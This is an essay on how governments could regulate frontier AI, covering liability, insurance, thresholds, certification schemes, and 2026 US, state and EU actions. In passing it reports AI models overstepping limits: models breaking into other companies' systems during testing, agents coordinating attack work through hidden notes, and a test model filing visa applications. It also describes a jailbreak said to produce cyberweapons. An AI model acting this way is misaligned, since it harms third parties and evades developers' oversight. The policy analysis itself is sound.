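If a customer uses Calder 4 to shut down a hospital network, the hospital can sue Calder. In an ordinary negligence case, the hospital has to show that Calder took too little care and that this caused the harm. Under strict liability, Calder would have to pay no matter how careful it had been. A model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, as the law already does for abnormally dangerous activities.

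Liability is attractive because no official has to know the right precaution. Calder knows its model best, and the threat of a large payment gives it a reason to look for precautions that a regulator might not think of. However, the court still has to work out what caused the harm, which is difficult if the attacker used three companies' models and a textbook. Ball also objects that judges and juries with no expertise would write the first AI safety standards, in whatever order the cases arrived. He says only about half of the money awarded in liability cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

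*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes making developers buy liability insurance, because bankruptcy caps what they can lose. The insurer would examine Calder before setting a price, require it to fix problems as a condition of cover, and examine it again when it began a major training run or published a model's weights. If the insurer judged the risk badly, it would lose its own money. Weil points out that car insurers fund crash-safety ratings because they have to pay for crashes. Officials would only have to set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay.

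Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, recount that American officials hoped in 2012 that insurers would push their customers into better computer security. Most insurers instead set prices by a company's revenue and industry, and they relied on questionnaires on which a company could truthfully report using encryption even if it had installed it badly. They did not expect the wave of ransomware attacks in 2019 and 2020. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that only rules set in advance are likely to change much. Insurers may not even want to cover AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that they can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist.

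Insurance is more promising for frontier developers than for ordinary companies with poor password security. An insurer could afford to keep engineers at each developer because there are so few of them and their premiums would be so large. But with only five customers, the insurer couldn't spread its risk much, and a weakness common to all their models could bankrupt it.

Weil concedes that private insurance can't cover the worst outcomes. COVID-19, for comparison, cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. An article in Lawfare proposes making all frontier developers share the part of a catastrophe's cost that the responsible company can't pay. Nuclear operators already do something similar, and it would give Calder a reason to worry about its rivals' safety. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if the disaster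 happens. Weil also wants courts to award large punitive damages after near misses, when the company still exists and can pay. These ideas extend liability to larger harms, but not to extinction, because no one would be left to bring a lawsuit.

### Which companies a rule should cover

Every regulation needs a test for when it applies, and early proposals mostly used computing power. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), at a cost of over $100 million. A developer can estimate both figures before training starts, so it knows whether the law will apply.

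But the computing power used in training is only a rough guide to danger. OpenAI's o1 models, released in September 2024, around the time of the veto, improved by working longer on each question, which uses computing power after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it was almost certainly below the threshold. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. It is also debatable whether to count a failed training run, or the computing power that another model used to write the training data, and a company could choose its answers to stay just under the threshold.

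A trigger based on measured capability is closer to the actual concern, but it gives a developer a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one brings the company under the law. Researchers also disagree about how to measure some of these dangers, such as a tendency to deceive.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than changes in training methods, and a high threshold exempts small firms.

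Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some risks don't belong to any one model. A spy might steal an algorithm, a new employee might sabotage the safety systems, or managers might quietly abolish a committee with the power to stop them. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, if one is a skilled agent that knows nothing about making viruses and the other is a weak model that knows how. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks because a bank's mistake can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a medicine that leaves the factory in good condition rarely becomes dangerous because of something its maker does later. Placing the duties on the company also means that nobody has to decide whether a modified version of Calder 4 is a new model.

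A developer could try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that such tricks would be obvious in such a small industry. Another objection is that cheap models from small companies may become dangerous too. They recommend spending heavily on society's defences and say that the frontier companies would still need their own rules, but admit that they have no very good answer for the rest.

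The table applies the triggers to Calder and two other invented companies.

| Company | More than 10^26 operations | Dangerous ability | More than $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calder** trains one huge model and spends $4 billion | Covered | Covered if someone tests for it | Covered |
| **Ferrier** runs hundreds of small models as a team and spends $2 billion | Missed | Covered if someone tests the whole team | Covered |
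| **Dunmore** trains one small model that can help make a virus and spends $60 million | Missed | Covered if someone tests for it | Missed |

ARI would cover a developer that has both started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Ferrier does not meet both conditions, so it would not be covered. Changing "and" to "or" would cover Ferrier but still miss Dunmore. ARI expects the regulator to adjust the threshold and eventually define frontier models by capability.

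### Models that never go on sale

A law must also specify when its duties begin. Suppose Calder finishes training Calder 4 in January and releases it to the public in June. In between, its researchers use the model to write software and design Calder 5. If the duties begin at release, they don't apply during those five months, when a spy could steal the model, or the model could damage the company's systems or tamper with Calder 5. The duties would never begin if Calder decided to keep the model for itself.

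Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model to trade on the financial markets and might never sell it. ARI says there is already evidence that models can reach dangerous capabilities in internal use before public release, so its blueprint defines "deployment" to include use by the developer's own staff.

### Private certification in exchange for legal protection

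Dean Ball's 2025 proposal is meant to produce good standards without a central regulator. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses several private organisations to write safety standards and certify developers. Calder can choose one of them or stay out. If it joins, the certifier audits it every year, and in return nobody can sue Calder under ordinary injury law for harm a customer causes by misusing its models.

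Calder loses this protection if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the certifier withdraws the certificate. Even with it, Calder remains liable when its own use of a model harms someone, and under other statutes such as consumer protection law. The commission can revoke a certifier's licence for negligence, and every developer that certifier approved then loses its protection.

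Ball thinks it is unreasonable to hold a developer responsible for whatever people do with a general-purpose tool. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the telephone company, for example. He also fears that any profession threatened by AI would lobby a single regulator, with doctors or lawyers seeking a rule that one of them must check the model's work. And he doubts that Congress would pay for a good regulator, since it underfunds the export-control bureau even though both parties support the bureau's AI work.

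Developers might choose the most lenient certifier. Ball tries to prevent this with a shared penalty. If Calder's certifier is lax with Ferrier, and Ferrier's model causes a disaster, Calder loses its protection too, so Calder should prefer a strict certifier. This might work with fifty developers, but if there were only five, three might use the same certifier, and the commission would hesitate to expose most of the industry to lawsuits because of one company's failure.

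Weil thinks the commission would also struggle to know when to act. To police the certifiers, it would need the technical expertise and independence that governments supposedly lack, and if it had those, there would be less reason to use private certifiers. The LessWrong post *Liability for misuse of models* is more favorable to Ball's scheme, but proposes that certifiers put up money they could lose and publish their test methods and results, and that developers remain liable, and insured, for large harms.

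In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Anton Leicht asks why a company would care about being sued later if it believed it was about to release a world-changing system, which is when the scheme matters most. Since the scheme is voluntary, the company could leave. Leicht expects the government would still need the capacity to step in, and fears it would let that capacity decay while private bodies did the routine work.

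Ball's reward also covers only misuse by customers, so it gives a developer no reason beyond its existing liability to prevent its own models from escaping. And as LawAI argues, legal protection is risky to grant while nobody is sure how large the dangers are or which precautions work.

Ball is open to a weaker version, in which full protection would apply only to harms below a set size, such as $500 million. Fathom, an allied non-profit that turned his idea into model legislation, goes further. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says the stakes are too high to leave participation optional where the risk is catastrophic. Fathom would keep the voluntary scheme for ordinary injuries and property damage. Making participation compulsory for catastrophic risks answers Leicht's main objection, but it also brings the scheme much closer to conventional regulation.

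### Government standards, with private help later

ARI's blueprint makes the opposite assumption, that private firms may help check safety but the government must decide what is safe enough. Each covered developer would write a safety plan for five kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, AI that automates AI research, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. In the plan, the company would explain how it tests for each risk, what result makes it act, and when it tells the government. A named officer would be responsible for the plan.

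After the first round of plans, the regulator would set minimum standards, drawing on the best company practices, CAISI's analysis and independent research. It would update the standards on a fixed schedule but could never lower the level of safety they require. Government examiners would test models and assign a standing team to each developer, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks.

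Private verifiers would be used only if the government certified that enough good ones existed. At first, the government and a verifier picked by the developer would both examine the company. Later, two verifiers, one picked by the developer and one by the government, could do most of the examinations. Developers would pay them through a fund that the regulator controls, and no verifier could depend too heavily on one client. The government would always do some examinations itself and would never delegate the decision on whether a plan is adequate.

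Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI has taken over their research, including the share of computing power that goes to AI working on its own and the share of its output that a person checks. They would have to file another report within four business days of a major change. Passing every examination would not protect a developer from lawsuits. Complying with a federal duty would replace complying with a state one only if the federal duty covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

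The blueprint's weakness is that it relies heavily on an office that doesn't exist yet. ARI hasn't chosen the agency or named a budget, although it says the examiners would need dedicated funding and hiring powers. The rule against lowering safety could also be hard to apply. If a costly precaution turned out to be useless, the regulator could drop it only by showing that the public would be no less safe without it, and nobody can yet measure that precisely.

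One sentence in ARI's proposal gives the government more power than the emergency procedure does. If someone disputes whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI wants the developer to "halt further development or deployment until the dispute is resolved". Read literally, this would let an examiner stop Calder 4 for months by disagreeing with its engineers, with no 72-hour limit and no judge. Congress would need to say who can raise such a dispute and set a deadline for resolving it.

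### Acting now or holding powers in reserve

ARI wants binding standards soon after the law passes. Winter and Bullock would start with reporting, transparency and whistleblower protection, then add audits, while building up government testing and expertise. They would delay tougher rules until the government understands the danger better because, they argue, regulators are bad at predicting technology and a bad rule is hard to remove. They support almost unlimited government spending on preparation. They think a 5% chance of improving the most important invention in history would justify the spending, even with a 95% chance of wasting the money.

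They expect the objection that a government with new powers will find reasons to use them. They reply that the powers they want now are mainly ways to gather information, which are hard to abuse, and that elected officials should supervise their use.

The plan is weaker at responding to alarming information. Suppose Calder's reports show in May that its model is slipping out of control. If the agency can only read reports, it doesn't really have stronger powers in reserve, because Congress has to pass a law before anyone can order Calder to stop. Winter and Bullock themselves note that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023.

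If-then rules are one way around this. Congress could grant the stronger power now but specify the evidence needed to activate it. The government could then act quickly if that evidence appeared, but couldn't use the power routinely. Writing the condition would still require some of the prediction that Winter and Bullock want to avoid.

### Three dangers

To prevent theft of a model's weights, the government should set fixed security rules and send inspectors who try to break in. Engineers and intelligence agencies already know a lot about protecting secrets, so the government can write good rules now. The rules should apply from the start of training, because a partly trained model may be worth stealing. Publishing the security details would help thieves. Approval at release would come too late, and a lawsuit would probably fail, since victims might never learn that the attacker had used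 a stolen copy.

Testers can check before release whether a model helps with biological weapons, so requiring approval before release makes sense. A rule triggered by computing power or company size would miss Dunmore. A better law would make every developer of a reasonably capable general-purpose model run a quick screening test. Only models with worrying results would need a full government test and a licence. Dunmore couldn't avoid the law by choosing not to test, and most small companies would only have to spend an afternoon on the screening. The law should be strictest about publishing weights, because published weights can't be recalled, while an emergency order can still withdraw a model that runs only on Calder's computers.

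Loss of control during internal research is the hardest problem to match to a power, because the model may have no release date and nobody knows exactly what safe conduct looks like. The government would have its best chance of noticing trouble with a general duty of care on the company, quarterly reports, protected whistleblowers and examiners on site. It would also need a stronger power in reserve. Suppose Calder reports in March that its staff check 40% of the changes that AI makes to its research software, and in June that they check 4%. An if-then rule could bar Calder from giving its models more independence whenever the figure fell below 10%. Staff could meet that target by approving changes after only a glance, so the examiners would have to watch some of the checking themselves.

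## What governments' first attempts have shown

Most of the powers described so far exist only in proposals, but governments have begun to use a few of them. In 2026 the Trump administration got two models taken off the market and a third held back without a new law. California's reporting rules applied throughout the year, and in August the European Union gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. It is too early to tell whether any of this has made a catastrophe less likely, but these cases already provide evidence about who can act, how fast and on what grounds.

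### Federal action without a new statute

Officials and companies announced more in 2026 than they carried out. The table separates the two, as things stood in early December.

| Date | Step | What happened | What is still a promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May | CAISI signs testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | CAISI can test more companies' unreleased models | Nothing specific |
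| 2 June | Executive order on advanced AI | Officials write a review procedure but don't publish it | Developers may submit models up to 30 days early |
| 12 June | Commerce Department restricts two Anthropic models | Anthropic switches both off for everyone | Anthropic will look harder for security risks |
| 25 June | News breaks that the White House has asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | About 20 organisations get the model first, and the public waits two weeks | Nothing |
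| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Signatures | Controls, audits and board oversight |
| 15 October | The Super Intelligence Force adopts its charter | Working groups start | A report and a system for reporting incidents |
| 3 December | The six companies set deadlines | None has fallen due | Auditors by 31 December, board reviews by 31 January |

The two steps that visibly affected a model both came in June, before the administration had finished writing its review procedure.

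### The executive order and its unpublished framework

President Trump set up that procedure in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave a group of agencies, including the Treasury and the NSA, 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides whether a model scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for showing such models to the government early.

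The order's 30 days end on the date a developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets it. If Calder wanted to share Calder 4 with selected companies on 1 May and release it to everyone in June, the government could have it from the start of April. The order's threshold concerns only hacking, so it would not cover a model that was bad at hacking but good at designing biological viruses. The order also gives nobody a right enforceable in court, so Calder couldn't sue if officials kept the model for 45 days.

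Officials met their deadline at the beginning of August, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that they would not say what the framework contained. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended a briefing for companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk. One of Nolan's sources said officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials from several agencies share the reviewing, so no single agency is responsible for it.

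The voluntary American scheme appears to leave out open-weight models. This is an odd gap, though the scheme was never likely to attract the Chinese companies that publish many of the best open-weight models.

Under one reported term, which goes further than many public proposals, the developer's own staff would have only limited access to the model during the review. This would reduce the danger from in-house use. But Calder's researchers could lose their best tool for a month, so Calder would have a reason to submit the model for three days or not at all.

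Keeping the hacking test secret makes good sense, since developers could train their models to fail a published one. There is much less reason to keep the rest of the framework secret, such as who reviews a model and what happens if the company disagrees with the reviewers. The order didn't classify those parts, but the White House official who spoke to Axios said only that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

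### The block on Mythos and Fable

The order's clause against compulsory licensing does not limit the government's powers under other laws, and officials used one of those powers ten days later.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). These were its newest and most powerful models, and it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026), so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

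The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws found in the demonstration were few, simple and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as one model with similar abilities.

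If Anthropic was right, the block protected almost nobody, because GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. CAISI's test results might have helped settle the matter, but that month the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

The Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement by private letter, using a power of its export-control bureau. Officials had fairly regularly sent such "is informed" letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

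Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and its legal citations fit the order badly. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, the department relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order also applied to people outside that group, like a Canadian nurse. The department also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

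A more basic problem is that Anthropic may not have exported anything. Its customers send questions and receive answers, but never get the model's weights or code. The export-control bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law covered it.

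The government could reply that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology. It could also point out that foreign companies can copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers. Rozenshtein, writing before anyone outside had seen the letter, thought the legal authority was plausible. The Harvard Law Review essay, which analyses the letter itself, is more doubtful and calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain".

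A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. A week later the controls were gone, so the courts may never decide the question.

### Who decided, and why it ended

The Commerce Department formally had authority over the decision. According to Transformer, the people whose influence mattered were Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, several business leaders and, apparently to a lesser extent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. CAISI's director attended technical meetings, but CAISI's tests seem to have made little difference.

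The department relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. On 30 June, after 18 days, it withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the announcement, in which Lutnick referred to the bureau's evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that a product reaches the wrong people. DW cites a letter in which Lutnick listed conditions Anthropic had accepted, such as proactively detecting and addressing security risks.

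Anthropic would presumably have said it was already doing that. It's unclear from the public explanation whether the company had fixed a serious weakness or the officials had decided there wasn't one.

### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic's models were still restricted, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI gave the model to around 20 organisations that the government had approved. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), officials would approve customers case by case, and it was unclear what made a customer eligible.

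CAISI seems to have mattered more this time. It ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI then announced a public release for 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given the company a green light, but a White House official denied this, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

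That may be legally correct. But OpenAI had just seen the government shut down its rival's best models, and it had said publicly that a staggered release was not its preference. Also, if officials deny making a decision, a company has nothing to appeal.

### The accord and the task force

The September accord is milder. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed it. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists board oversight alongside the audits and internal controls. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) also mentions protections against AI systems gaining access they were not meant to have. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message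 to the companies as "police yourselves".

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that must report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Andrew Ferguson, who also chairs the FTC, is one of the vice chairs. Its other members include the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

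The force adopted its charter on 15 October. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, this started a 120-day period, which would end on 12 February 2027. The meeting discussed no new laws or rules, but it commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cyberattacks, biosecurity and control of models. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

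After the force dealt with an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, its leaders warned all AI companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would "not be tolerated". They did not say what would happen to a company that ignored the warning, and the force cannot impose penalties itself.

The companies' new deadlines make the accord easier to check. By 31 December each of the six is supposed to have a team monitoring model safety, an outside auditor, and a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. If Calder had signed, anyone could find out on 1 January whether it had hired an auditor, but it would be much harder to find out whether the auditor was allowed to see anything important.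 Since the standards are internal, a company could also meet the January deadline with very lax ones.

### What the speed cost

The Commerce Department took two models away from hundreds of millions of people in one evening, which a new statute could not have done. That speed would have mattered a great deal if Fable really could have produced working cyberweapons for anyone who asked.

The government saved time by leaving out safeguards that make a decision fair and predictable, such as a published criterion, written reasons and a way to appeal. Anthropic said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. The company had an obvious interest in saying so that weekend, but Dario Amodei had asked for the same thing in an essay before the letter arrived.

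The lack of criteria also affects what other developers learn. Suppose Calder wants to avoid a block next summer. It can't work out how strong its safeguards have to be, because a rival model with similar hacking abilities stayed on sale while Anthropic's models did not. But it does know that a few presidential advisers helped get Anthropic's models restored, so it may decide to hire another lobbyist instead of another safety engineer.

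Federal testing succeeds if officials find dangerous weaknesses before release and developers fix them. Nobody has published a count of such cases, and in May the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer looked at the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In them, the companies credit the British AI Security Institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is almost the only evidence available. It is weak evidence that CAISI's tests failed, because CAISI may have found vulnerabilities that the companies were not free to mention.

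### California, New York and Illinois

State legislatures acted more slowly and in public. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, about a year after a state senator introduced it, so it has the longest record of the three.

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use in-house. This duty is unusual because it applies to models that may never go on sale.

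A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, which normally deals with earthquakes and wildfires. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Only the attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, which Calder would bring in within half an hour if its revenue were $20 billion a year.

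New York's RAISE Act has a similar scope, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It sets up an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet. Illinois followed with a similar law. AEI argues that this general approach is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

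SB 53 has had some documented effect. In December 2025, for example, Anthropic published a safety plan written to comply with it. Large developers are now legally required to follow their own safety plans, which were only promises before the law.

The first public dispute showed how hard this can be to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own plan required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, saying its plan's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

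To settle this, state lawyers would have to interpret a technical sentence that OpenAI wrote. Vague wording gives a developer an advantage in such a case, and SB 53 does not require precise wording. A developer may also weaken its plan, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The definition of an incident is a bigger weakness. SB 53 counts the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control only if it leads to death or injury. The other two categories are harm from a catastrophic risk that has happened, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If a foreign intelligence service stole Calder 4's weights and nobody had been hurt yet, Calder would probably not have to report it, even though a warning would be most useful at that point.

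Real incidents raise the same difficulty. By August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during testing. In the OpenAI case, according to an account Nolan relays, agents left one another notes in an internal software repository, shared partial methods of attack and divided up the work. That might count as deceiving the developer, depending on how much it increased the risk of a catastrophe. Even an alarming break-in would probably not count if it involved no injuries and no deception.

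From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. New York's office will also have to report every year. These figures will be hard to interpret, since an increase in reports could mean that the industry had become more dangerous or more honest. It would help if each summary showed how many incidents officials first heard about from the developer and how many from the news. If the law works, officials should hear about most incidents from developers first.

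### The European Union

The EU has given its regulator the strongest formal powers of the three, but it took the longest to do so. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Agents*. The Commission's AI Office could begin to enforce those rules on 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

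In June 2026 the EU postponed another part of the Act, the rules for high-risk uses of AI such as screening job applicants. Those rules will now take effect in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The delay doesn't apply to the rules for general-purpose models, although developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

The AI Office can demand documents, test a model, require changes and, if necessary, order a company to withdraw the model from the European market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Calder, which has $20 billion in worldwide revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million. Developers can appeal fines to the EU's courts.

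Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Act still binds companies that don't sign, but they have to show compliance in another way. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act has relatively little on malicious misuse, while the code sets out extensive precautions against it. Much of the substance of the EU's rules therefore depends on a code that industry helped to shape and that companies can decline to sign.

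The signatures are a documented effect, but they show only what companies agreed to do. Fines will probably take much longer. A case that the AI Office opened on the first day it could would now be only four months old. Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it two years later. At that pace, a model could be obsolete before the Commission decided whether its developer had broken the law, so the office's power to demand quick changes may matter more than the fines.

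Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act is better suited to AI that answers questions than to agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but when the same system was then tried at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. A regulator that had examined it only at Anthropic would have got the wrong impression, and periodic checks can miss such failures.

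Responsibility is also divided between the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities, which supervise many of the products that other companies build with them. If a German firm sells an agent based on Calder 4 and the agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the German authority may have to find out whether the firm or Calder caused the problem, and ask the AI Office for help if it was Calder. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this could delay urgent action.

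The office also has little power outside Europe. It can keep Calder 4 from European customers, but it would struggle to stop Calder from training the model in Texas or using it in-house in California. In June, by contrast, a letter from Washington cut off every European user of Fable within hours, and no European official had a say.

The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to evaluate by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. The office could pass that evaluation without having made any model safer. It would be more informative if the office recorded each weakness it finds, whether the developer fixed it, and how many days the fix took. The office could start with the first model it examines and publish the totals without revealing the weaknesses.

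## How regulation can make the problem worse

A safety rule can be useless, as when a developer would rather pay a small fine than comply. It can also leave people in more danger than they would have faced without it, and this added danger is called induced risk. People who think AI is harmless often warn about induced risk, but two of the more useful warnings come from writers who accept that AI could be catastrophic.

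### Two warnings

Maxwell Tabarrok's 2024 post *AI Regulation is Unsafe* set off the LessWrong discussion described earlier. Tabarrok agrees that AI companies put the world at risk, but doubts that governments would reduce the risk. He argues that politicians gain little by preventing human extinction, because most of the harm would fall outside any one country, and perhaps after the next election. They gain more from beating foreign rivals and from pleasing small, well-organised groups. A government that restricts private AI would therefore still build AI for its armed forces. Tabarrok says this happened with nuclear technology, when governments cracked down on civilian use while racing one another to build weapons.

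He also thinks campaigners lose control of what they start. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's warning that superhuman machine intelligence might be the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Other senators asked about royalties for local news and for the country singer Garth Brooks.

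A commenter called cousin_it asked why anyone should then trust companies, which care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that a retiring farmer won't ruin the soil in the last season, because that would lower the price of the farm, whereas a retiring politician has nothing to sell. This argument works for damage that a buyer can see and put a price on, but it works badly for extinction. Calder's shareholders would lose their investment, but the share price doesn't include the value of eight billion other lives. Tabarrok concedes that companies' incentives are also badly misaligned in important ways. Another commenter pointed out that leaving companies alone doesn't stop governments from building dangerous AI themselves.

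The most useful exchange was between Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo, the commenter who argued that "we have to try" and who had recently left OpenAI. Ngo feared that rules strict enough to satisfy the most worried people might themselves cause a catastrophe, either by leading to totalitarian government or because officials turned out to be worse than companies at controlling AI. Kokotajlo asked which proposals would do that. He said he wouldn't publicly call for more regulation in general, and would start by making companies tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret project. That left the two disagreeing about particular rules, which is much easier to settle.

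*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a 2023 post, consists of four short stories, two of which involve an invented AI safety agency. The writer doesn't expect them all to come true, since some contradict others. One commenter replied that aircraft manufacturing has several of the same faults, yet flying is probably safer than it would be without regulation. The writer answered that people broadly agree on what makes a plane safe but disagree about whether AI is a harmless tool or will kill everyone, so a law might preserve the opinion of whoever happened to win a political fight.

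A rule can have serious faults and still do more good than harm, but many such faults have causes that anyone can look for in a bill before it passes.

### Capture

Calder could gain or lose billions of dollars depending on how a rule is worded, while an ordinary voter has little reason to read it. So Calder sends people to every meeting, supplies the data and explains the technology. Over time, officials come to rely on Calder's account of what is safe and what is practical.

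The FAA, the aviation regulator, depended on Boeing in this way. The law lets the FAA delegate safety checks to a manufacturer's own employees. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, examined the results after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 47 staff, 25 of them engineers and technical project managers, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. They dealt with 1,500 Boeing employees who did most of the certification work for the FAA. By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the certification, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. This included plans covering MCAS, the software that pushed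 both planes' noses down.

Boeing later agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation, according to the inspector general's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021). Yet Senate Commerce Committee staff found that even during the MAX's recertification, Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

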